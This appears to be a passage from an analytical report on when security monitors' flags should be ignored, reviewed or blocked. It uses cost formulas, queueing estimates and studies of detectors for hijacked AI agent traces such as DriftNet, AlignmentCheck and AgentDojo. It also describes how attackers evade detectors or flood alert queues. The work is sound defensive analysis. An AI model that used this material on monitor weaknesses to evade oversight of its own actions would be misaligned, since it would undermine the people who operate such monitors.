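Review helps when attacks are more common among flagged events than among all events, which requires a likelihood ratio above 1. An analyst can then dismiss the false positives and keep the attacks. If the ratio is 1, the analyst can still find attacks by investigating, for example by asking the employee who started a task whether it was legitimate. But the same investigation would find attacks just as often among unflagged events, so the alerts don't help the analyst choose what to investigate.

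Some monitors of agent traces clearly meet this condition, at least in tests. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) built a small detector that flagged 763 of 775 hijacked traces and only 14 of 947 others. They read all 14 false positives and found the same causes as in poor monitors, including visits to outside websites, security patches, cleanup commands and log inspection. These false positives were so rare that a flag is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 67. At a 1% base rate, about 40% of the detector's flags would be correct.

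However, one AI model generated all of those traces, and a detector can learn patterns specific to that model instead of the signs of an attack. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on the same collection and tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real agents. The detector that had caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of harmless ones now flagged 22.5% of hijacked sessions and 22.4% of harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio fell from 4 to about 1. This example of an uninformative alert is firmer than Del Rosario's because the test covered 2,294 hijacked and 392 harmless sessions. A rebuilt version of DriftNet's design also did no better than chance on AgentDojo.

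The table compares these monitors at the same base rate of 1%:

| Monitor | Harmful events flagged | Harmless events flagged | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Del Rosario's model | 60% | 66.7% | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| Abbasi and colleagues' detector on AgentDojo | 22.5% | 22.4% | 1.0 | 1.0% |
| Del Rosario's first retraining target, worst case | 75% | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Del Rosario's first retraining target, best case | 85% | 30% | 2.8 | 2.8% |
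| AlignmentCheck with an open model, on AgentDojo | 90% | 17% | 5.2 | 5.0% |
| DriftNet on synthetic traces | 98.5% | 1.5% | 67 | 40% |

Meta's AlignmentCheck needed no training on either benchmark, and its alerts remained informative on both, though to very different degrees. When Abbasi and colleagues ran it with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, its likelihood ratio was about 23 on AgentDojo and 2.8 on the synthetic traces.

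## Choosing between no action, an alert and a block

An operator can respond to a flag by ignoring it, raising an alert or blocking the event. The best response depends on how bad the consequences of each would be if the flag is right and if it is wrong, so even an informative alert may be the wrong choice.

### Three expected costs

Let p be the probability that a flagged event is harmful, L the loss if a harmful event succeeds, and B the loss from blocking a harmless one. An operator who does nothing loses L with probability p, so the expected loss is pL. An operator who blocks the event prevents L but loses B if the event is harmless, so the expected loss is (1 − p)B.

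Every alert costs r to review, whatever the reviewer finds. The reviewer recognises a share s of harmful events, but these have already done a share d of their damage by the time anyone acts. The harmful events that the reviewer misses do their full damage. The reviewer also mistakes a share f of harmless events for attacks, and each mistake leads to a wrongful block.

| Response | Expected cost per flagged event |
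|---|---|
| No action | pL |
| Alert | r + p[(1 − s) + sd]L + (1 − p)fB |
| Block | (1 − p)B |

The monitor's false-positive rate is not in the table because it matters only through p, which also depends on the true-positive rate and the base rate. L covers only harm that would occur after the monitor raises the flag, because no response can prevent earlier harm.

### A worked example

Suppose a successful attack costs $100,000, a wrongful block costs $500 and a review costs $40. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 90% of attacks, but only after a fifth of the harm is done, and wrongly confirms 2% of harmless events as attacks. With an alert, 28% of the expected harm still occurs: 10% from attacks the reviewer misses and 18% from attacks caught late.

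| Probability that the flagged event is harmful | No action | Alert | Block | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $50 | $64 | $500 | No action |
| 0.5% | $500 | $190 | $498 | Alert |
| 1% | $1,000 | $330 | $495 | Alert |
| 5% | $5,000 | $1,450 | $475 | Block |
| 25% | $25,000 | $7,048 | $375 | Block |

An alert is cheapest when p is between about 0.07% and 1.6%. Above that range, a block is cheaper, even though about 98% of blocks are wrong when p is 1.6%.

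At the boundary, there are about 62 harmless events for every harmful one. Blocking all 63 costs about $31,000 in wrongful blocks. Sending them to a reviewer costs about the same, and nearly all of that is the $28,000 of expected harm from an attack that the reviewer misses or catches late. The reviews cost about $2,500, and the harmless events that the reviewer wrongly confirms cost about $600.

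If a wrongful block costs $5,000 instead, an alert is the cheapest option when the chance that a flag is correct is between about 0.2% and 15%. At 15%, 85% of blocks are still wrong.

Meta's AlignmentCheck, run with an open model, had a precision of about 5% at a 1% base rate. On these figures, its operator should block if a wrongful block costs $500 and alert if it costs $5,000. The monitor and its error rates are the same in both cases, so the operator cannot choose between an alert and a block from a high false-positive rate alone.

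A false positive can also do more harm than a missed detection. Bursztein (2018) says in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* that Gmail's users don't mind spending a second or two on an occasional spam message, but don't want to miss an important email. Google therefore tuned its spam filter to divert only 0.05% of good emails, and accepted that it would let through 0.1% of spam. If losing a good email is 1,000 times as bad as seeing a spam message, and nobody reviews the filter's decisions, the filter should divert only messages that are at least 99.9% likely to be spam.

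The rule also applies to unflagged events. At a 1% base rate, and when a block costs $500, an alert is the cheapest action for every trace that Del Rosario's model checks, whether or not the model labels it malicious. A monitor is useful only if its output changes which action is cheapest for some events.

### One monitor, several responses

Precision is an average over all flagged events, and the right response can differ from one score to another. The invented monitor from the start, which checked 1,000 events of which 20 were harmful, had three possible thresholds. Sorting the events by score gives:

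| Score | Harmful | Harmless | p | Cheapest if B = $500 | Cheapest if B = $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the high threshold | 10 | 5 | 67% | Block | Block |
| Between middle and high | 6 | 44 | 12% | Block | Alert |
| Between low and middle | 3 | 147 | 2% | Block | Alert |
| Below the low threshold | 1 | 784 | 0.13% | Alert | No action |

Suppose a wrongful block costs $5,000 and the operator uses only the middle threshold. The 65 flags have an average precision of 25%, which is above the 15% boundary, so the operator would block them all. But 50 of those flags have a precision of 12%, so reviewing them would be cheaper than blocking them. The operator should choose two thresholds, one for alerts and a higher one for blocks, and check the precision of the events just above each.

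### When an alert is never the best choice

For some costs, there is no value of p at which an alert is cheapest. Review is most valuable where doing nothing and blocking cost the same, which happens when p equals B/(L + B). If it isn't worth paying for there, it isn't worth paying for anywhere. This gives a condition for alerts to have any place:

r < [LB / (L + B)] × [s(1 − d) − f]

The first bracket is the expected cost of either alternative at that point, which is $498 in the example with a $500 block. The second is the share of the harm that the reviewer prevents minus the share of harmless events that the reviewer wrongly confirms, or 0.72 − 0.02. Multiplying the two shows that a review is worth up to about $348. If a review costs more, the operator should ignore the less suspicious flags and block the rest.

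Poor reviewers can also rule out alerts. Someone who confirms harmful and harmless events equally often makes the second bracket zero or negative, so even a free review would be a waste. Delay has the same effect:

| Share of harm done before the reviewer acts | Alert is cheapest if B = $500 | Alert is cheapest if B = $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06% to 4.3% | 0.16% to 33% |
| 20% | 0.07% to 1.6% | 0.19% to 15% |
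| 50% | 0.11% to 0.81% | 0.31% to 8.1% |
| 80% | 0.28% to 0.55% | 0.77% to 5.6% |
| 90% | Never | 1.5% to 5.1% |
| All | Never | Never |

An alert that arrives after all the harm is done may still help the operator prevent the next attack. The formula leaves out this and other benefits. For example, Cavusoglu et al. (2002), in *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security*, point out that manual investigation also identifies the type of attack, which helps staff limit the damage. But staff can also investigate after a block, so these benefits are often a reason to review blocked events rather than to let them run.

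### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea of a classifier that can decline to decide is much older than AI monitors. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes it, each rejection carries a fixed loss, and the system rejects an input when the expected loss from classifying it is higher.

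If the reviewer is perfect and instant, only r is left in the alert formula, which becomes Chow's rule. With a $500 block, an alert would then be cheapest for any p between 0.04% and 92%, so the common rule that an unreliable monitor should only raise alerts is about right. But if reviewers missed just 1% of attacks and acted after 1% of the harm was done, the upper limit would drop from 92% to 18%.

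In research on "learning to defer", a model of the expert replaces the fixed cost. The system uses past cases and the expert's recorded decisions to learn which cases to hand over, so it can keep those the expert tends to get wrong. In the alert formula, s and f would then vary with the kind of event. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) cites Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) as examples of this research. In most of it, one model is paired with one person and the system learns from stored data.

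Experts can handle only a limited number of cases. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) divides cases into batches, such as a day's work, and limits how many each expert can take from each batch. It sets the limit per batch because a monthly limit would let the system send a month's cases on one day. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for testing these methods on fraud detection, also lets researchers vary the share of experts who are absent. The method in the 2026 paper learns what each expert is good at while the work is under way.

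When the queue is full, a team should start with the events where ignoring and blocking are about equally bad, because reviewing those saves the most money. If a block costs $500, these are the events with p near 0.5%, where a review saves about $308. A review saves only about $22 when p is 0.1% or 1.5%. An analyst who works down from the highest score will spend most of the day on events that the system should have blocked.

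Backlogs also build up over time, which a formula for a single event can't capture. Yue and Çakanyildirim (2007), in *Intrusion Prevention in Information Systems*, modelled a firm that chooses both how sensitive its detector is and whether to investigate alarms or reject the activity outright. A larger L always favours blocking over an alert in the formula above, but a high damage cost does not by itself favour rejection in their model, because the best choice also depends on how fast alarms accumulate and how fast staff can clear them.

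### Waiting for another flag

An operator who ignores one signal can still act on the next. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long to wait before acting, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The optimal policy is hard to apply in practice, so the paper also derives a simpler "myopic" one. In simulations, the myopic policy did better than "m-strike" policies, which act after a set number of signals.

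Suppose 1 user session in 10,000 is hostile and the monitor has a likelihood ratio of 16. If the monitor's errors are independent, the probability p that a session is hostile is 0.16% after one flag, 2.5% after two and 29% after three. If a block costs $5,000, the operator should ignore the first flag, send an alert on the second and block on the third. If a block costs $500, the operator should send an alert on the first flag and block on the second.

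Waiting for a second flag can also replace a review, because the second flag is a free check with the monitor's own true-positive rate (80%) and false-positive rate (5%). If an attacker does 10% of the harm between flags and a wrongful block costs $500, waiting for a second flag and then blocking has an expected cost of about $70, compared with $95 for an alert on the first flag and $160 for never acting. The alert becomes cheaper if the attacker does more than about 30% of the harm between flags. Waiting is also a poor choice if the attack is a single event, or if the same harmless habit would set off the monitor again.

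In Hammar and Stadler (2021), *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, the defender must decide when to take each of several actions. One is to revoke users' certificates so that an intruder loses any accounts they have taken over. The last is to cut off all outside access, which stops the intruder but also ends service to customers. The defender sees only alerts and login attempts, and uses them to update the probability that an intrusion has begun. For the simpler case of a single action, *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) proves that an optimal policy is to act as soon as this probability passes a fixed threshold.

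*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) reports that the method with several responses beat other learning and change-detection methods on a replica of a 31-server system. But the simulated attacker follows a fixed sequence of steps, and a real one may adapt. Jung and colleagues point out that attackers who know a detector's time window can evade it by scanning more slowly.

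Jung and colleagues' port-scan detector usually needs only four or five connection attempts to identify a scanner. One of the two laboratories that supplied their data had been blocking scanners automatically for years, using an older method. The laboratory reported that attackers generally took a few hours to break into a machine when the blocking failed, compared with days to weeks when it worked. Its staff found wrongful blocks mainly through complaints to the help desk. The researchers took this as evidence that such errors were rare, though some of the people wrongly blocked may not have complained.

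The tradeoff between speed and false alarms applies to monitors in general. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026), a review of methods for detecting changes in a data stream, describes how designers limit false alarms over a chosen period or over the whole life of a monitor. A stricter limit usually makes a given method slower to detect a real change.

### How fast attackers move

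Some attackers now leave very little time for review or waiting. Security companies often measure "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine to others on the network. CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report* (2026) reports that the average for criminal attacks in 2025 was 29 minutes and the fastest case took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes. *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, 2026) reports a similar average of 34 minutes in the security company ReliaQuest's own cases, with a fastest time of four minutes.

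Data theft usually takes longer. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which covers more than 750 major incidents, puts the time from first access to data theft at 72 minutes in the fastest cases. According to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), these cases are the fastest quarter of intrusions, for which the figure was 285 minutes a year earlier.

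AI agents are part of the reason. In an interview reported in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike described an agent that a hacking group used to run 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, or about one every three seconds. He said CrowdStrike had tracked about 26 attackers using agents in the previous 30 days, more than in the whole year before. Attackers also target AI services. The *Threat Hunting Report* (CrowdStrike, 2026) describes a campaign to abuse access to AI models in which attackers made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

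Other attacks are slow. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, gives the median time before an intruder was noticed in 2025 as 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. The report also covers criminals who break in and then hand their access to another group. The median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations involved such a hand-off, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

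All of these companies sell security services, several sell automatic response, and their reports highlight the fastest cases. The companies also see mostly serious attacks, many of which other defences had failed to stop. Still, the two breakout averages agree fairly well, even though they come from separate sets of cases.

The share of harm done before review therefore depends heavily on the type of attack. An analyst at the Illinois computing centre took three and a half hours to cut off the hijacked server. In that time, an intruder among the fastest quarter in Palo Alto Networks' figures would have begun stealing data. If a spy stays for 122 days and the harm builds up evenly, less than 1% of it would occur during a day-long review. An operator could reasonably block on signs of ransomware and send alerts on signs of espionage, even if both kinds of flag had the same precision.

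### Automatic containment and reversibility

Some security products now cut off a machine without waiting for a person. Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which a user opened a malicious file that ran code from the attacker's website. Two detection engines raised alerts within the same second. Microsoft's Defender software took 102 seconds to combine the evidence and choose a response, and the machine was offline 26 seconds later. The whole response took 128 seconds, which is far below the average breakout time, but the fastest intruder in CrowdStrike's data would still have moved to another machine first.

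Defender isolates a machine only after combining enough evidence to reach a verdict, and Microsoft keeps these verdicts at 99% precision. This is much stricter than the worked example would suggest. With a loss of $100,000 and the same reviewer, a boundary at 99% would make sense only if a wrongful isolation cost about $2.8 million. However, 99% is an average, and the least certain isolations may be less likely to be right. Even if those were only 80% likely to be right, the implied cost would be about $114,000, which is a lot for disconnecting one workstation.

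Microsoft may have good reasons for caution, because it sets one standard for many customers and a single faulty update could isolate thousands of machines at once. That would do far more damage than the same number of errors spread over a year. A company that knows its own machines and can restore them quickly might reasonably accept lower precision. Feminella and Keyes also recommend automatic isolation only for "high-confidence threats", but they don't say how confident an operator should be.

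The cost of a wrongful isolation depends on how easily staff can undo it. Defender's isolations expire after a set time and leave the machine connected to security services, and staff can end them early. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that staff can also re-enable disabled accounts. The response is therefore closer to a hold than to a permanent block. If an isolated employee loses $50 of work an hour, a ten-hour isolation costs $500 and a one-hour isolation costs $50. At $50, a wrongful isolation costs little more than a $40 review, so reviewing before acting is not worthwhile at any value of p. The operator should isolate whenever p is above about 0.05%.

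The harm from an attack is often much harder to undo than a block. Nobody can take back stolen data, for example. If the block is easy to reverse, blocking early also gives the operator time to learn more. But a block can sometimes do the more lasting harm. An hour offline may be trivial for an office laptop but dangerous for a machine that controls a factory process. Bursztein recommends an appeals process to limit the damage from a classifier's mistakes, but an appeal helps only if someone answers it before the blocked person has lost what they needed.

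Attackers can exploit automatic containment too. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) cites a research paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, which warns that under certain conditions an attacker could use Defender's automatic response to disable all of an organisation's user accounts. Each wrongful block does more harm when many happen at once, and an attacker may be able to cause that.

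### Costs that are hard to estimate or compare

Operators rarely know L to within a factor of ten, and the boundaries are almost inversely proportional to it. If a block costs $500, blocking becomes cheaper than alerting at a precision of about 14% when an attack costs $10,000, and at 0.16% when it costs $1 million. The average loss may also depend mostly on a few disasters that the operator has never experienced. This uncertainty is a serious problem for setting an exact threshold, but it matters less for flags far from any boundary. At a precision of 67%, for example, blocking is the cheapest response at either loss.

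L and p must also refer to the same event. At the Illinois centre, an operator who multiplied the precision for attempted attacks by the loss from a successful attack would overstate the expected harm by a factor of several thousand.

Estimating p is also difficult. If an operator checks 300 flagged events and finds 5 attacks, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 3.8%, which is on either side of the 1.6% boundary. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of input. Choosing the wrong response near a boundary is fairly cheap because both responses cost nearly the same there. If the true precision is 1%, blocking instead of alerting wastes about $165 per flag.

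Attackers may also change p by reacting to the monitor. *The value of intrusion detection systems in information technology security architecture* models this reaction and finds that a detector benefits a firm only if its detection rate is above a critical value, which depends on what attackers stand to gain and lose. Above that value, the detector deters attacks. An operator who blocks more may therefore face fewer attacks later, which could lower the monitor's precision even though the policy is working.

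Another objection is that the costs fall on different people. A company that closes a customer's account loses a subscription, while the customer may lose years of work. If someone uses a chatbot to defraud a stranger, the stranger bears most of the loss. A company that counts only its own costs will get both B and L wrong. Even with every cost included, the formula ignores who bears them, so it treats 100 wrongful blocks of one security researcher the same as one wrongful block for each of 100 people, although most people would consider the first much less fair. An operator can address this by limiting how often the system may block any one person, then choosing the policy with the lowest total cost within that limit.

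Some harms also have no agreed dollar value, and there is no obvious number of locked accounts that equals one injury or one breach of privacy. But an operator still has to choose a threshold, and any threshold implies such a number. Blocking at a precision of 1.6% means locking out about 62 innocent users for every attack stopped. People can judge whether that is acceptable without putting a dollar value on the lockouts or the attack.

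## What expert review costs

The worked example priced each review at $40 and assumed a reviewer was always available. At a large service, a false-positive rate that looks low can require more reviewers than the operator could hire.

### From error rates to headcount

Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions a day and its monitor flags 1% of the harmless ones, producing about 100,000 false alerts a day. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the service needs nearly 16,700 hours of review a day, or about 2,800 reviewers working six productive hours each. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, there would be about 5,000 false alerts a day, which about 140 reviewers could handle.

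These are the people who have to be at work each day. If everyone works five days out of seven, the service needs about 3,900 or 195 employees, before allowing for holidays and sickness. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* counts 192,900 such analysts in the United States in 2025, so 3,900 would be about 2% of them.

Real teams are far smaller. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that the most common size for a security operations centre is about ten full-time staff, and that 79% of centres run around the clock. A team of ten covering all hours would have about two people on duty at any moment, and could handle about 260 alerts a day if it did nothing but ten-minute reviews. The network monitor at the Illinois computing centre raised about 24,000 alerts a day even after tuning, and reading them all would take nearly 700 reviewers.

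### What a review takes

Good measurements of review time are rare. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) found no standard way to measure analysts' effort. Most industry figures give elapsed time, which includes the time an alert spends waiting.

*SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports, from a user study with ten practitioners, that an analyst at a large internet company needs 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert. Over 12 weeks at Adobe, engineers who knew a service averaged 18 minutes per alert, and support staff who covered all services averaged 33 (*Agentic Observability*, 2026). Those alerts were about IT operations rather than attacks. The support staff also had to pass some alerts on to the engineers, so review by lower-paid staff does not always cost less.

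The median American information security analyst earned $129,180 a year in May 2025, or about $62 an hour. After adding 43% to wages for taxes, insurance, pensions and paid leave, Casoria and colleagues put the hourly cost at $59 for a junior analyst, $78 for a mid-level one and $101 for a senior one. Their effort figures come from experience, not measurement. Combining the two gives a rough price per alert:

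| Severity | Work per alert | Cost per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 minutes | $11 |
| Medium | 30 minutes | $34 |
| High | 60 minutes | $83 |

Their model is based on 1,000 alerts a day and the assumption that automation removes every false positive, which leaves 208 alerts for people to review. Those take about 69 hours. If all 1,000 reached the analysts and took just as long, they would take 227 hours. The total cost therefore depends more on how well false positives are filtered out before they reach analysts than on whether the analysts earn junior or senior wages.

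### The cost of each real case

The cost of finding one real case is the cost per alert divided by precision. Suppose 100 of the 10 million sessions are seriously harmful and the monitor catches 90 of them. If a review takes ten minutes and a junior analyst spends six of eight paid hours reviewing, each alert costs about $13. With a false-positive rate of 1%, precision is 0.09% and each real case costs about $14,700 to find. With a rate of 0.05%, precision is 1.8% and each case costs about $750. If reviewers recognise only 90% of the real cases they see, both costs rise by about 11%.

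An average can hide some very expensive cases. For the invented monitor that checked 1,000 events, the cost per case in each band of scores, at $40 a review, is:

| Score | Alerts | Real cases | Cost per real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the high threshold | 15 | 10 | $60 |
| Between middle and high | 50 | 6 | $333 |
| Between low and middle | 150 | 3 | $2,000 |
| Below the low threshold | 785 | 1 | $31,400 |

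An operator who reviews everything above the low threshold pays an average of about $450 per case, but the last three cases cost $2,000 each. The operator should compare that $2,000, not the average, with the harm that finding those cases would prevent.

The price of a review affects which flags to ignore much more than which to block. In the worked example where a block costs $500, increasing the review price from $13 to $83 raises the boundary between ignoring and alerting from a precision of about 0.03% to 0.13%, but lowers the boundary between alerting and blocking only from about 1.7% to 1.4%. At a precision of 0.09%, a flag is worth reviewing if the review costs less than about $55.

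### Waiting in the queue

Alerts arrive irregularly, so they queue even when the team has enough hours in the day to review them all. The simplest model has one reviewer, alerts that arrive at random and handling times that vary randomly around an average. The average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is then:

average time in the system = average handling time / (1 − load)

Load is the share of the reviewer's time that alerts take up. At 80% load, an alert spends 5 times the handling time in the system, and at 95% load it spends 20 times. The table gives the results for ten-minute reviews, with columns for teams that share one queue:

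| Load | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 13 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 50 minutes | 28 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 95% | 200 minutes | 103 minutes | 27 minutes |

A lone reviewer has to be idle for a fifth of the shift to keep the delay at 50 minutes, so cutting hours to remove that idle time would make the delay longer. Even 50 minutes is longer than the 29 minutes that the average criminal intruder takes to reach a second machine, according to CrowdStrike. Bigger teams need proportionally less idle time. The figure of 2,800 reviewers assumes none, so the backlog would keep growing, but adding a few per cent more people could keep delays short.

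### Bursts and deliberate floods

The model assumes a steady average rate, but in practice alerts come in bursts. Suppose two reviewers can handle 12 alerts an hour and normally receive 9.6. If 120 extra alerts arrive at once and the team works in order of arrival, a real alert that comes in just afterwards waits ten hours. The team clears only 2.4 more alerts an hour than it receives, so the backlog lasts for about 50 hours. An alert that arrives a day after the burst still waits about five hours.

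An attacker can cause such a burst on purpose. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) notes that the channel between a detector and its operator has a fixed capacity, so bogus alerts can fill it and neutralise the detector. *RADAMS* (2021) describes attackers who launch feints so that operators fail to inspect the alert from the real attack. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021) compares this with an ordinary denial-of-service attack, in which useless requests exhaust a computer. The attack is easier against a monitor with many false positives, because harmless-looking activity is enough to trigger alerts.

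The 2008 paper proposes limiting the flow of alerts during a flood while letting through those that fit together as steps of a plausible attack. An operator can also block instead of alerting. In the worked example, a flag with 1% precision should trigger an alert if reviewers act after 20% of the harm is done, but a block if they act after 80%. Reviewers act later as the queue grows, so the threshold for blocking should fall. An attacker who knows this could flood the queue to get legitimate users blocked, so the operator should also cap the number of automatic blocks.

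### Spending a fixed budget

Most teams cannot hire more reviewers whenever alerts increase. They can review only a fixed number of alerts a day and need to find as many harmful events as possible within that limit. The natural measure is recall at a fixed review budget, which is the share of all harmful events that the team finds if it reviews only as many alerts as it can handle.

Suppose the service with 100 harmful sessions a day can review 1,000 alerts a day. Monitor A catches 90 of the harmful sessions and flags 0.1% of harmless ones, so it raises about 10,000 alerts. Monitor B catches only 60 but flags 0.01% of harmless sessions, so it raises about 1,060. If reviewers pick alerts at random, they find about 9 harmful sessions with A and 57 with B. Monitor A has the higher true-positive rate but is a much worse choice for this team, unless its scores rank the harmful sessions near the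 top.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports a related measure, "Investigation Load", which is the share of alerts that a screening system sends to an analyst. It warns that this must be read alongside the share of attacks missed, because a system that dismisses every alert has a load of zero. It also reports the share of dismissed alerts that are harmless. Like overall accuracy, this figure nearly always makes a system look better than it is when attacks are rare.

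A ranking of alerts should account for the possible loss as well as the score. If the operator will not block automatically, a 1% chance of a $1 million breach should come before a 20% chance of a $10,000 one. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) surveyed 87 core studies of how to filter, rank, group and explain alerts in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. They argue that ranking by severity alone is inadequate, and that an organisation without an inventory of its important machines is unlikely to gain much from more advanced methods. They recommend evaluating a ranking on as many alerts as the team handles in a day, but most of the ranking studies they reviewed still report ordinary classification measures.

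One attack at the Illinois centre caused 1,101 alerts, which a reviewer could have grouped and handled as a single case. DeepCASE, one of the systems in the survey, groups similar sequences of events so that analysts can label a whole group at once. In its evaluation, this cut their workload by about 90% and underestimated the risk of fewer than 0.001% of events. But an analyst who wrongly dismisses a group dismisses every alert in it. The evidence on grouping comes mostly from laboratories. Ndichu and colleagues list 11 representative studies of grouping and reconstructing attacks, nine of which relied on datasets from one programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency.

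A team that cannot review every alert can still review a random sample to measure precision. At the internet company, an automatic tool investigated 53,849 alerts. People checked ten cases a day, 980 in total, and found that over 96% of the investigations had succeeded. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about one percentage point. At 15 minutes each, the checks would take about 245 hours, compared with about 13,500 for all the alerts. The checks were worth doing because the company's earlier tool had reported a much higher success rate for itself than the 64.7% that Li and colleagues found by hand.

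Reviewing only flagged events cannot show how many attacks the monitor misses. A random sample of unflagged events can, but it has to be very large. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged sessions and find nothing harmful, up to about 3 in 10,000 could still be harmful. The check would take 28 reviewers ten days, yet at 10 million sessions a day, the monitor could still be missing anywhere from none to about 3,000 harmful sessions daily, compared with 90 caught.

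It is more efficient to sample heavily just below the threshold and lightly elsewhere, then weight the results. Suppose 20,000 sessions score just below the threshold and a review of 2,000 of them finds four harmful ones. The operator would estimate that the monitor missed 40 harmful sessions in that band, with a plausible range of about 10 to 100. The operator learns little from this about attacks that the monitor scores as entirely harmless. Finding those requires a source that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as planted test attacks or complaints. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 77% of respondents said that user reports trigger a response from their team.

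### Rules that silence alerts

An operator can also shorten the review queue by adding exclusions to detection rules. If an exclusion removes five false alerts a day that each cost $13 to review, it saves about $24,000 a year.

In the public collection that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied, most exclusions then stayed in place for years. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up ignoring more than at the start and 37 ignoring less. Maintainers were no quicker to remove an exclusion when its rule was the only one in the collection that covered a type of attack. If they removed an exclusion at all, they usually did so within a year.

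Dhananjeyan and Kumaran plausibly suggest that exclusions accumulate because people review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops it from firing in exactly the cases someone would need to re-examine. Exclusions per rule rose from under 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026, so growth in the number of rules does not explain the accumulation.

One rule detects programs that load a Windows component used to manage backup copies. Backup software does this, and so does ransomware just before it encrypts a disk. Maintainers gave the rule 27 exclusions, and 24 remain. The other three are gone only because someone rewrote them slightly. One of the remaining exclusions covers everything in the "Program Files" folder. According to a comment, users should replace it with the specific programs they run, but the broad version had been in place for three and a half years.

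The study detected exclusions automatically. One author checked a sample and confirmed 83% of the cases he or she could decide. The rules come from a shared collection, and a working security team might prune its own rules more often. But many organisations copy these shared rules and inherit the exclusions.

Rechecking every exclusion would take a lot of time, so the study proposes starting with the file-path entries that are both broad and open to an attacker without special access. These are about 12% of the file-path entries, or 657, and reviewing them at half an hour each would take about 330 hours. Another 18% name one specific file in a protected location, and a team can leave those alone. Putting an expiry date on each new exclusion would spread the work out.

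### Paying for labels

Instead of writing exclusions, a team can retrain the model that screens its alerts. This also takes reviewers' time, because someone has to label the new examples. In *STRAL*, Ndichu and Ozawa (2026) measured the gains and losses from such updates.

STRAL watches for changes in the distribution of the model's scores. When it detects one, it requests labels for up to 50 recent events, half with scores close to the threshold and half with the highest scores. It then updates the model. In a second version, called Guard, each update must also pass a check on older labelled events, and STRAL discards it if it raises false positives or lowers recall. The researchers compared both with a "frozen" model that never changed. The table shows the two larger of their four tests:

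| Test and model | Recall | False positives | Labels requested | Detections lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wazuh, frozen | 99.16% | 522 | 0 | – |
| Wazuh, STRAL | 99.07% | 546 | 582 | 6 / 1 |
| Wazuh, Guard | 99.13% | 471 | 732 | 2 / 0 |
| NAD-CD, frozen | 36.11% | 1,400 | 0 | – |
| NAD-CD, STRAL | 40.29% | 3,517 | 2,000 | 2,328 / 3,000 |
| NAD-CD, Guard | 36.11% | 1,400 | 3,550 | 0 / 0 |

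On Wazuh, Guard removed 51 false positives but required 732 labels, about 14 for each false alert avoided. If labeling an event takes as long as reviewing an alert, the team loses time unless the improvement lasts well beyond the test. The loss is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because analysts would have reviewed some of the high-scoring events anyway.

On NAD-CD, STRAL increased recall by finding 3,000 important alerts that the frozen model had missed, but it missed 2,328 that the frozen model had found. An analyst who had learned to rely on the old model for certain attacks could therefore miss them after the update. Guard prevented these losses by rejecting all 71 proposed updates, so the team would have needed 3,550 labels and ended up with the same model. On the full dataset of 8.45 million events, Guard accepted one update out of 511. That update added 1,935 detections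 with no losses and no extra false positives, but the process used 25,550 labels, or over 4,000 hours of review at ten minutes each.

All of these tests replayed old data and supplied every label instantly and without error. Ndichu and Ozawa did not measure analysts' time, and real analysts are slower and sometimes wrong. An operator should therefore treat the label counts as a minimum and compare old and new models event by event before switching.

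### Costs outside the payroll

Some reviewers are hard to hire at any wage. In Crowley's 2026 SANS Institute survey, security leaders named people, ahead of technology, as the main limit on funding their priorities. Lack of skilled staff was the most common operational challenge, though only 14% of respondents chose it. SANS sells training, and security vendors sponsor its reports, so both have some interest in this finding.

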